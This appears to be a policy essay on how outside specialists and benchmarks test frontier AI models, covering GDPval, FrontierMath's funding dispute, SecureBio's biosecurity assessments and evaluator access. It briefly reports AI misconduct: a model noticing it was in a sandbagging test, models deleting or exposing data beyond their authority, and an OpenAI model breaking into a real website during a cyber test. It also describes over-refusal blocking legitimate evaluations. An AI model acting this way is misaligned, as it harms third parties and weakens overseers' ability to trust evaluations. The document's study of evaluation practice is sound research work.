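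| ChemBench | University chemists | Chemical knowledge and reasoning | None | – | – |
| LabSafety Bench | Academic researchers | Questions and scenarios about laboratory hazards | None | – | – |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Surge AI, with tax specialists | 50 tax assignments | None | – | – |

"None" in the fourth column means only that the test does not appear in these three documents. A lab may have run it without publishing the result, or reported it in a longer system card. Anthropic's September card, for example, includes a legal benchmark in its chapter on general capabilities.

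### GDPval and the professionals it compares with models

OpenAI built GDPval to measure how well models do paid work. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the test covers the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP and, within each, the highest-earning occupations done mostly on a computer. It has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations, which include compliance officers, film editors and real estate brokers. The professionals whose work supplied the tasks averaged 14 years' experience, according to *GDPval* (2026).

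Each task is based on work a professional has produced, and the model has to deliver a finished product. In one example from The Decoder, a mechanical engineer has to design a test bench for a cable-winding system from technical specifications, then hand over a 3D model and a slide presentation.

An expert in the field then looks at the task and two deliverables, one from the model and one from a human professional. Without knowing which is which, the expert picks the better one or calls a tie. The leaderboard gives both the model's win rate and its rate of wins plus ties. If a model wins 40 comparisons out of 100, ties 15 and loses 45, its win rate is 40% and its rate of wins plus ties is 55%. The second figure can make the model look better than the professionals, but their rate by the same measure is 60%.

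In updated results from 2026, the best model won or tied about 74% of its comparisons with professionals, and several other models were above 50%.

Google DeepMind reports a version of the test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, which gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess. On the usual Elo formula, a model rated D points above another should win this share of their comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

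Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, rated 1,628, should beat Gemini 3.7 Flash, rated 1,525, about 64% of the time. Google's card gives no rating for a human professional, so these figures don't show whether either model is good enough to replace or assist one.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a GDPval score. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) calls this an odd omission, because OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence by whether a system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The launch post doesn't explain the omission. OpenAI may still have run the test, but it evidently didn't need to publish a score to release the model.

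GDPval would be an awkward basis for a release rule because a ruinous mistake in a contract can count as one loss, the same as a clumsy layout. Its tasks also suit models better than much professional work does. In *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, Transformer points out that models did best when the brief, the data and the requirements were all laid out for them. They seemed to do less well in occupations where someone has to work out what a client wants.

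### How lawyers' tests reach the labs

*LegalBench* (2022), which describes the benchmark's prototype, argues that lawyers are best placed to identify tasks that meaningfully measure legal reasoning. Its builders organised the project around data, so lawyers could contribute examples and correct answers without having to build a model.

The legal tasks are based on IRAC, a scheme lawyers use to analyze a case: identify the issue, state the rule, apply the rule to the facts and reach a conclusion. In an invented dispute over a tenant's deposit, the issue is whether the landlord returned it too late, and the rule is a law that allows 30 days. To apply the rule, a lawyer has to decide whether the 30 days began when the lease ended or when the tenant handed back the keys. A model might state the law correctly but count from the wrong day. Testing each step separately would reveal this error,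 but a single mark for the whole case might not.

The LegalBench prototype had 44 tasks from four areas of law. The 2023 paper has 40 authors, mostly from universities and law schools, with one from the legal software company Casetext. LegalBench therefore probably reflects the concerns of legal scholars more than those of practicing lawyers.

Harvey has a more direct route to the labs because it is their customer. It tests new models before their general release, while a lab can still change them. GPT-5.2 scored 89.8% on BigLaw Bench during its early-access period, according to Harvey's *Building in Active Guardrails With GPT-5.2*. Harvey also evaluated Gemini 3 Pro on legal drafting while working with Google towards that model's general release. A bad result could have reached decision-makers at the labs before launch, but it isn't known whether one would have delayed either release. Harvey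 does decide whether its own clients get each model.

The labs use Harvey's results to sell models. Google's *Harvey* (2025) presents BigLaw Bench as a customer's confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason about law. OpenAI's Astra post quotes Harvey's head of applied research praising the model's legal work but gives no Harvey score. Google's August card reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 90.7% on Harvey LAB-AA, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 90.1%. The table's first two rows are prices, which suggests that Google meant the table for people choosing a product.

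Legora, another legal AI company, described its trial in more detail in Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Legora had Astra check every figure in a set of draft accounts against 41 documents. Astra found all four errors that Legora had planted, including a £500,000 gap in the revenue note, and completed about 50 more checks than the previous model. Legora measured an improvement of nearly 40% on this workflow, but an average improvement of about 3% across all the tasks in its own legal benchmark. Checking the accounts tested work with numbers more than legal reasoning, so the 3% figure is probably more relevant to buyers who want help with contracts.

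### Engineering, chemistry and laboratory accidents

OpenAI lists BenchCAD in the "professional" section of its results, beside tests of office work. Astra scored 95.9%, against 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 84.3% for Claude Fable 5.1. The Claude score comes from a version with three modifications, so the comparison isn't exact. Anthropic has also used a demonstration as evidence of engineering ability. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch before release.

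None of the three documents includes a test of industrial control or of process safety, which is the work of preventing fires, explosions and leaks in industrial plants. Agents' Last Exam covers many professions, but OpenAI reports only an overall score for it. Astra scored 59.3%, compared with Sol's 53.6%, but these scores don't show whether the remaining failures were badly formatted spreadsheets or errors that could injure someone.

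In chemistry, safeguards have limited which models can be compared. Astra scored 49.3% on MedChemBench, an internal OpenAI test, but OpenAI could not include Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 in the comparison because they refused most of the questions. The refusals were probably caused by Anthropic's filters against misuse. A lab's decision about weapons risk can therefore prevent chemists from testing its models, though the results of chemists' tests have no known effect on that decision.

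LabSafety Bench covers laboratory accidents, with 404 realistic scenarios and 765 multiple-choice questions that follow US Occupational Safety and Health Administration protocols. For each scenario, the model has to identify the hidden dangers and, in a second task, respond to a high-stakes situation.

Suppose a student asks a model how to dispose of leftover nitric acid and mentions a waste bottle that already contains ethanol. The two can react and release enough gas to burst a closed bottle. If the model only tells the student to wear gloves and label the bottle, its advice is correct but misses the danger. An experienced supervisor would probably notice the risk, but the student may be asking the model because no supervisor is there.

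The researchers tested 19 models, and none was flawless. The models adapted poorly to complex scientific scenarios, which is worrying because hazards in a real laboratory are rarely as neatly laid out as they are in an exam. Additional training on examples substantially improved the smaller models, but other advanced methods helped surprisingly little. The researchers advised laboratories to prefer the best-performing models and to use them only under human oversight.

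The study first appeared in October 2024, so its scores are weak evidence about current models, which may be much better. But the training result suggests that some of these failures can be fixed, and a lab that ran the test before release would have time to try fixing them.

### Why a poor score triggers no rule

A low score on any of these tests is of little use in a safety framework, because capability thresholds are meant to catch models that are too capable. Labs worry more as a model's score on the virologists' test rises. A model that overlooks the nitric acid is not capable enough, and measured against a capability threshold, that failure would make it look less dangerous.

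The frameworks also cover only a few subjects. Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3.7 Flash for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; and machine-learning research and misalignment. In the weapons category, some expert red teamers got accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios they tried. This put the model at an "alert threshold" but below the critical level. There is no equivalent alert for poor performance in law or tax.

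Most professional mistakes are also far smaller than the catastrophes these policies address. A chemical plant accident could conceivably be serious enough, but a model that gave an operator bad advice about a pressure valve would still not reach OpenAI's chemistry threshold, which is about deliberate threats.

Some everyday workplace harms do count as safety problems, if the model causes them by exceeding its authority. In a second launch page, for business customers, OpenAI describes a test of situations in which a model might expose confidential information, share a dashboard too widely or delete data. Astra produced unintended outcomes in 2.4% of cases, compared with 22.0% for Sol, and OpenAI lists the result under alignment. Deleting a client's tax records without permission is therefore an alignment problem, while giving the client bad tax advice is a capability problem, even though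 the bad advice could easily cost the client more.

### Who should catch an ordinary mistake?

Labs have good reasons to leave most of these mistakes for the firms that use their models to handle. A lab releases one model for thousands of purposes. If a model had to pass a test in each of GDPval's 44 occupations, it could be held up for being bad at real estate even if it was excellent at programming. Someone would also have to decide how many mistakes were acceptable in each occupation, and that depends on how people use the model. A law firm, unlike OpenAI, knows whether a lawyer will check a draft and what harm an error would do.

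A model with a low score may also do safe and useful work. The best model on DAYJOB: Tax, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed only 10.8% of the time, but passing requires meeting at least 95% of the criteria that tax experts wrote for the assignment. An accountant might find a draft that met 90% useful and correct the rest. Legora expects this kind of arrangement, in which its software does the exhaustive comparison and an expert remains responsible for the judgement. OpenAI supports this arrangement by letting business administrators restrict which websites and applications Astra can use, and it left enterprise access off by default at launch.

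The argument is much weaker when there is no expert. In one of Surge AI's cases, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. Either date preserves a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, which usually requires her to have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. But she could lose the tax break if the sale slips past August 2027. Astra didn't mention that deadline in any of its five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus mentioned it every time.

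A tax adviser reviewing Astra's answer would probably add the deadline. Anna doesn't know the deadline exists, and nothing in the answer is wrong enough to make her suspicious. OpenAI began offering Astra to individual subscribers within days of its launch, and the controls it advertises to business administrators don't help someone in her position.

A human adviser with a blind spot harms only their own clients, but a popular model can repeat the same omission to everyone who asks a similar question. Suppose a million people a week ask a model for financial advice, and one answer in a thousand costs the user $2,000. The losses would come to about $104 million a year, a large sum but far below the hundreds of billions that OpenAI's framework counts as severe harm. Because each person loses a modest amount separately, it may take a long time for anyone to notice the pattern.

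Labs could respond to such results without withholding a model. Google already has launch conditions for one kind of harm to individuals. According to its card, Gemini 3.7 Flash met the "required launch thresholds" for child safety, which expert teams had developed. The card doesn't give the thresholds, but they show that a lab can set release conditions outside its catastrophic-risk framework. A milder rule might be enough for tax or laboratory safety. If a test showed that a model regularly missed a certain kind of deadline or hazard, the rule could require the lab to add instructions to its consumer product before launch, much as Anthropic did for mental health on claude.ai.

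It seems right to leave ordinary errors to the deploying firm when that firm has professionals who read the output. But with ChatGPT, claude.ai and the Gemini app, the deploying firm is the lab or its parent company. It can't test every profession at once, but it could start with the subjects that people most often ask about without an expert to check the answer.

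## What do labs and evaluators gain or lose when outside tests are used?

Labs choose most of the outside tests they run, and they have reasons both to welcome and to avoid them. A good result on a respected test is more convincing than a company's praise for its own product. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims, make the methods more independent and add expertise. Outside tests also give engineers a target they need, and if a program can grade the test, engineers can compare two versions of a model in a few hours and keep the better one.

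Test results can also affect how much money the whole field gets. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that AI systems' poor results on a US military research agency's speech test in 1987 helped cause a long funding shortage. Interest returned in 2012, when a neural network easily won an image-classification contest.

A test that reveals a danger can delay a launch while the lab builds safeguards, and journalists and competitors can quote results that reveal a fault. A published failure rate could also become evidence in a lawsuit. For example, a bereaved family's lawyer could cite Claude Sonnet 5's 63% score on conversations about suicide and self-harm to argue that Anthropic knew about the weakness. That argument would be harder to make against a company that had never run the test, so the risk of a lawsuit can discourage labs from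 testing.

### Why labs report progress more readily than faults

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental cost, and scored the detail of each evaluation from 0 (none reported) to 3 (enough to understand the result). Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The gap is partly due to the method, because the researchers searched for outside studies on each subject, so those studies were bound to contain an evaluation, while developers got a zero for every subject they left out.

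The change over time is better evidence. Developers reported much less about environmental costs after the third quarter of 2023, even though they had already shown that they could report them, so technical difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason for the decline. One developer said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything." Another said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or meet a legal requirement. These comments come from just ten interviews, but they are consistent with the decline.

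Hate speech and other sensitive content were an exception. Developers reported on them more consistently, and interviewees explained that business customers worry about their reputations. So labs will test for problems that concern their customers.

A hard capability test is easier for a lab to adopt than a test for a fault. Nobody expects the model to pass a hard capability test at first, so a low score does little harm, and every later gain reflects well on the lab. The first results from a test for a fault reflect badly on the lab, but it can still present them as part of an improvement if it publishes after fixing the problem, as OpenAI did with GPT-5's mental health scores.

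### Why specialists write hard questions

Academics need publications, and a test that no model can pass makes a striking paper. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that the press also rewards dramatic findings about what a model can do. A model that does something alarming 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that does it 50% of the time, so an evaluator gets little extra attention for measuring the rate carefully.

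The most important result for routine professional errors is how often they happen. Suppose a model misses the warfarin interaction once in 500 answers. A pharmacist would need to collect about 5,000 answers to see ten such failures, and the resulting paper would report that the model was right 99.8% of the time. That error could still harm many people if the model is widely used. But a set of hard diagnostic puzzles would take less work to test and be easier to publish. Academics also get little credit for correcting last year's test questions.

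Pay can have the same effect. Data vendors want questions that current models get wrong, because a lab gains little from training a model on questions it already answers correctly. Surge AI's tax test, which even the best model usually failed, also showed labs how much tax expertise they might still want to buy. This commercial interest doesn't make the test wrong, but a vendor has less reason to publish a test that models already pass.

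Specialists who hope for another contract, a job or early access to the next model may also go easy on a lab, both in the tests they build and in what they say about the results.

### FrontierMath

The best-documented conflict of interest over an expert-written test involves FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they signed confidentiality agreements and Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email. The post's author believed that most of them expected the questions and answers to stay fully private.

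On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model and a FrontierMath score of just over 25%. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models had scored less than 2%. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had most of the problems and solutions, which many of the mathematicians who contributed to it had not known.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI as its funder until around the o3 launch. But Epoch acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it could have told contributors an AI company was sponsoring the work. The contract therefore explains why the mathematicians didn't learn OpenAI's name, but not why many didn't know a lab was involved at all, for which Epoch was responsible.

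OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI agreed not to train on the problems, though only verbally.

Critics on LessWrong replied that OpenAI would still have a large advantage if it promised not to train on the test. It could run the test on many small experimental models and keep the design changes that raised the score. A rival that got one score from Epoch for each finished model couldn't do this. One contributor also doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept even a written promise. Epoch's lead mathematician, however, thought that the o3 score was legitimate and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results, but he said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had done its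 own evaluation.

For that evaluation, Epoch planned a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still own and see the questions. He had wanted a test on problems that nobody at the company had seen. His objection seems right, because a company that has the questions can work out the answers or practise on similar problems.

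Epoch later entirely withheld 20 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all 290 questions but only 237 solutions. The table compares the two groups, using results from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model | Part of the benchmark | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where it did not |
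|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions, their scores would probably be higher in the third column. In Tier 4 the scores were much lower there, and Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. This is decent evidence against crude memorisation, but the withheld problems may have been easier. Comparing a rival model's scores on the same two groups would be a better check, since no rival had the solutions. Even that might miss the advantage the critics described, because design changes that OpenAI chose with the help of the test could improve its models on both groups.

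In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 in the set. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The benchmark's main page discloses OpenAI's funding.

Epoch chose different terms for its next project, a collection of unsolved research problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch alone owns the collection and sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions. Anyone can buy access, though OpenAI was the only buyer when the project launched in July 2026. The sales help cover the project's cost, most of which is payment to mathematicians. A buyer can still use the programs as a target, but it can't memorise answers that nobody has found, and a correct solution would be valuable in itself.

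### Commissioned safety tests and data vendors

OpenAI stood to gain from a high FrontierMath score. A lab that commissions a test of dangerous biology has mixed incentives, because a high score may oblige it to add safeguards that annoy customers. The worry with the virology tasks that Anthropic commissioned, for example, is that the lab will get too low a score, which could happen without any dishonesty if it gives the model poor tools or too little time. The outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 raised a similar concern about its RNA design task.

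To solve that problem, someone outside the lab has to check how the lab ran the test, or rerun it and publish the result, as SecureBio already does for some of OpenAI's models. Withholding the answers from the lab wouldn't solve it.

Data vendors can make it harder to know whose interests are involved. The FrontierMath mathematicians eventually learned who had paid for their work, but a specialist who sells questions through a vendor may never find out. Vendors can also become evaluators. Scale AI, which sells training data to labs, announced that the US government's AI safety institute had chosen it as an independent evaluator. Developers could have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. This probably makes developers more willing to take part, but it lets them withhold bad results. Scale would also be evaluating models from companies that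 might buy its data.

### How a lab can choose its best score

A lab can mislead readers with accurate scores if it publishes only the flattering ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most.

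The benefit of submitting several versions comes partly from luck. Suppose a company submits ten equally good versions, and random variation in the votes gives each score a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 31 points too high on average. In the study's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, enough to win about 64% of comparisons. The researchers also submitted several versions to the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage even with identical models.

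The same thing could happen when a lab runs a practitioner's test in-house. If the staff try several harnesses and report the best result, readers need to know how many they tried. A related problem arose with Meta's Llama 4 models, released in 2025. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

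A missing score is weaker evidence that a lab is choosing which results to publish. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no results on two older tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The best models already score close to the maximum on both, so the results would give readers very little information. That explanation is less convincing for the GDPval score that OpenAI did not publish for Astra, because models still had room to improve on that test. Cost might explain it, since human experts have to judge the work.

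Keeping questions private makes it harder to prepare for them, but it doesn't ensure that a test measures the right thing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI companies and 51 groups of users. Switching from public to private tests narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which skills the private version rewarded. The researchers built some of the mismatch between tests and users into the simulation, and they treat its results as hypotheses for others to check. Still, the point is plausible for a profession such as medicine, where a private exam on rare diseases would be a poor test of whether a model notices a common drug interaction.

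### Publicity and independence

Leicht suspects that even alarming results help labs. A model that can scheme or assist with advanced biology sounds powerful, which suits a company that says it is close to human-level AI. The company can draw attention to such results through its system cards and by deciding which evaluators get access. Leicht also fears that people will learn to ignore alarming results if an ordinary release follows each one.

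The desire for publicity explains why labs publish some frightening scores, but not everything they do with them. Anthropic's biology filters on Claude Fable 5 also blocked many harmless questions, and annoying paying customers is an expensive way to get publicity. Anthropic could have welcomed the attention and still been sincere about the danger, so outsiders probably can't settle the question by guessing at motives. They can check whether the company gave anything up because of the result.

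A second criticism is that evaluators are too close to the companies they test. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that an evaluator may depend on one lab's contracts, own its shares or later take a job there. They compare this with Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from the company it was auditing.

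However, few people know how to test an advanced model, and many of them learned by working at a lab. A rule that excluded everyone with lab experience could leave the job to people who would miss more problems. That is a good reason to let them work as evaluators, but not to let them judge a company whose shares they own.

Practising specialists may be freer to offend a lab than firms that only evaluate AI models. A pharmacist or virologist usually has a career outside AI, while such a firm may depend on a handful of customers. Specialists lose some of this freedom if they need the lab's permission to test an unreleased model.

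Evaluators can have conflicts of interest that don't involve labs. Leicht notes that some donors fund both evaluation groups and policy groups that want governments to rely on evaluations. In California, Dan Hendrycks helped draft an AI safety bill while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. He later resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost political support because of it.

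### Changing who pays and who can publish

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose the evaluators and pay them. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. The nearest existing example is the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, initially ran.

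Such a fund would make it harder for a lab to punish one evaluator by cancelling a contract. But the companies could still jointly stop contributing if they disliked the results, and the fund couldn't make any of them hand over a model. Koivula and Tlaie also want evaluators to rotate between companies, as auditors of listed British companies must. That would be difficult in a specialty where only a few groups can do the work.

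Donations are another source of money. AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of leading labs, when The Decoder reported on its launch. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving in October 2026, as well as paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. A grant of that size makes it easier for Epoch to refuse a contract with bad terms.

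An evaluator that takes a lab's money can still criticise the lab in public if it keeps publication rights. xAI paid Epoch AI to assess the mathematical ability of its Grok 4 model, and Epoch kept full editorial control. In *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, Epoch's reviewer praised several of the model's abilities but called some of xAI's performance charts misleading, partly because xAI had reported scores with a programming tool on competitions meant for work by hand. The contract has to cover more than scores, however. For FrontierMath, Epoch was free to publish results for any model but needed permission to reveal who had funded the test.

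Payment that depends on the result is an obvious danger. Dave and colleagues report that the AI Evaluator Forum has proposed minimum conditions covering such payment, access to models, and when an evaluator should step aside. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on similar independence requirements. A fixed fee removes the direct reward for a favorable result, but an evaluator may still want to please the lab in the hope of another contract.

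None of these arrangements stops a lab from running ten tests and publishing the best three. Epoch's review of Grok 4 suggests that when companies grade competitions themselves, they should publish the grading guide in advance and the model's answers afterwards. Labs could similarly announce which professional tests they will run on their next model. Readers would then notice if a result was missing.

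## What access does an outside specialist need, and who gets it?

An outside specialist can test only the version of a model that the lab makes available, which limits what the results can show. Suppose a virologist asks a public chatbot why a cell culture keeps failing, and it declines to answer. The model may not be able to answer, it may be able to but have been trained to decline such questions, or a separate filter may have blocked the request. The virologist can't tell which without a different kind of access.

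*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. The table lists the main kinds of access and information, roughly from shallowest to deepest.

| What the lab provides | What a specialist can conclude | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the product treats ordinary users today | What the underlying model is able to do |
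| Paid programming interface | How often a released model gives a certain answer over thousands of trials | How the consumer product behaves, since the lab adds its own instructions there |
| Pre-release model | Whether there is a fault or danger while the lab can still act on it | Whether the finding holds for the final version |
| Filters switched off | What the model itself answers or declines | What it knows about subjects it has learned to refuse |
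| Helpful-only model | What the model is able to do, even on dangerous subjects | How the released product would respond |
| Model internals and custom training | Whether the model has abilities that ordinary questioning misses | Whether people could use those abilities in practice |
| Internal documents | Whether the lab's evidence supports its claims | Anything the lab did not record or share |

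Specialists don't always need the deepest access. A psychiatrist who wants to know how claude.ai responds to people in distress has to test claude.ai itself, because Anthropic's added instructions made a large difference to Claude Sonnet 5's results. A helpful-only model would be useless for this. A virologist who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon may need deeper access, because testing the public product may show only that the safeguards are working.

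Access to internals mostly helps with rare or hidden behaviour. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word. If a dangerous answer appears once in 10,000 attempts, a specialist who can read only the answers may need tens of thousands of them to see it a few times. Access to the probabilities lets the specialist estimate the rate more directly. But labs rarely share these probabilities, because outsiders can also use them to work out trade secrets such as the model's size.

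Some evaluators can also read a model's reasoning traces, the working it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might block its deployment, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its traces contained moderate or stronger signs that it thought it was in an alignment test. Its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than the answers alone suggest.

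Internal documents let specialists check work that they couldn't repeat. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it tested whether someone could retrain the model to be dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. Few outsiders have the equipment for that experiment. OpenAI instead had outside assessors review its methods and results over several weeks, as it explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company changed the experiment in response to some of the assessors' suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting others. This kind of review could suit many practitioners, who know what a laboratory procedure involves but can't run a large training job.

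The length of access can matter as much as its depth. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations, but Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Short access therefore favours organisations that have already built their tests.

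### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two pre-release snapshots of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, which included only six weekdays, and switched off the biological content filters. SecureBio ran four sets of questions and two sets of tasks for AI agents, and three of its biologists questioned the model by hand.

The question sets gave the clearest results. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, 56.2% on molecular biology methods, 64.7% on dangerous human pathogens and 53.2% on very rare expert knowledge. It outscored the human experts on all four, except for one person who had answered only two of the rare-knowledge questions. The model refused at most 4.9% of the questions in any set, so refusals hardly affected the scores. Access without filters was enough to measure this kind of knowledge.

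Switching off the filters was not enough for some of the agent tasks, because it removed the programs that block requests but not the tendency to refuse that the model had learned in training. One set of tasks, called ABLE, takes an agent through nine steps of designing a protein with specialised software. GPT-5.5 refused so often that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions from the remaining attempts. On the planning step, every attempt contained a refusal.

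The three biologists all had PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience. They spent about 22 hours with the snapshots. In one exchange, the model received a research aim and a description of some samples, and proposed experiments that largely matched a real follow-up study. The study was unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have copied the plan from its training data. A lab's own staff would struggle to set a test like this, because it depends on a working scientist's unpublished results.

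The refusals also made it hard to judge the model's knowledge of two of the biologists' virology specialties, which were among the fields where their expertise mattered most. The model answered more freely, and well, on subjects outside virology.

SecureBio also did not systematically test the model's resistance to misuse. It saw the model redirect many risky requests, but left open whether the safeguards would stop a determined person. It couldn't fairly compare GPT-5.5's refusals with GPT-5.4's because it had tested GPT-5.4 with the filters on. OpenAI could reasonably use the assessment as evidence of GPT-5.5's knowledge, but not as evidence that the finished product was safe to release.

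OpenAI gave SecureBio more access in June, including a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The ordinary version refused a task about evading DNA-synthesis screening. The helpful-only version scored higher on it than any other model SecureBio had tested, although its method would be inconvenient to carry out. An evaluator with only the ordinary version would have seen the refusal and learned nothing about this ability.

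After the limited release, SecureBio tested the safeguards. Sol answered 99% of harmless biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best systems refused more than 90%. For GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI supplied an ordinary pre-release version, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards, so SecureBio could study the model's abilities and its refusals.

### When the model refuses the test

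Most specialists test models with both the filters and the trained refusals in place. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of SecureBio's questions on human pathogens, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Opus 4 also refused more than half of the molecular biology test, which covers routine techniques such as growing bacteria with added DNA and identifying proteins in a sample. A university biologist could not have published an accurate account of Opus 4's knowledge of ordinary laboratory work from the questions it answered.

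Anthropic lets some people use models without the filters after staff check that their organisation is legitimate, follows the company's policies and has good information security. These conditions are reasonable, but a biosecurity institute can probably meet them more easily than a microbiologist at a small hospital.

Refusals are a much smaller obstacle for lawyers, accountants and most doctors. An accountant can test whether a chatbot misses a tax deadline without a helpful-only model. The clinicians at Mount Sinai found serious faults in ChatGPT Health using the public product, but they lacked access before launch, when OpenAI could have acted on the results without exposing patients to the faults.

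### Confidentiality and hazardous content

Early access comes with restrictions on what a specialist may publish. OpenAI requires outside assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under one contract excerpt that OpenAI has published, an unreleased model's output is confidential, as are any findings the assessor makes by using it. The assessor can use the findings for non-commercial research and education, but needs OpenAI's written approval to publish them.

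In this contract, a model or individual snapshot is unreleased if it isn't public on the proposed publication date. A biologist who finds a fault in a snapshot that OpenAI later replaces may therefore need permission to describe the fault, even after the finished model is public. Another excerpt exempts approved publications and results obtained from the public version. The biologist could repeat the test on that version and publish the results freely, but too late to influence the launch.

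OpenAI has approved detailed reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular, so its review does not prevent publication altogether. Outsiders can't see what the review changed or stopped. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, notes that labs and evaluators usually work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and that labs sometimes don't name the evaluators they used.

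Specialists also have confidential material to protect. A hospital may want to test a model on real patient records, and people who write test questions don't want them to end up in training data. OpenAI says it has offered arrangements under which it retains no data "where needed", which would help with both problems.

Biologists also have to keep some findings from the public. SecureBio does not publish several of its question sets, and when it quoted one of GPT-5.5's answers, it replaced the sensitive parts with descriptions in brackets. This is clearly right for dangerous material, but it prevents other virologists from checking the questions or judging the full answer. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs facing the same problem could redact details that aren't essential to a result and show the full material only to evaluators with strong security.

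### Security after the summer of 2026

Labs began to demand more of evaluators after several cybersecurity tests went wrong in July 2026. Irregular meant to isolate its tests from the internet, but a configuration mistake left them connected. An OpenAI model then broke into a real website whose address happened to match the name of the test's fictional target. The AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests, where models from OpenAI and Anthropic also acted outside the exercise. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would review how it handles evaluators' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects of evaluators on isolation, monitoring and incident reporting.

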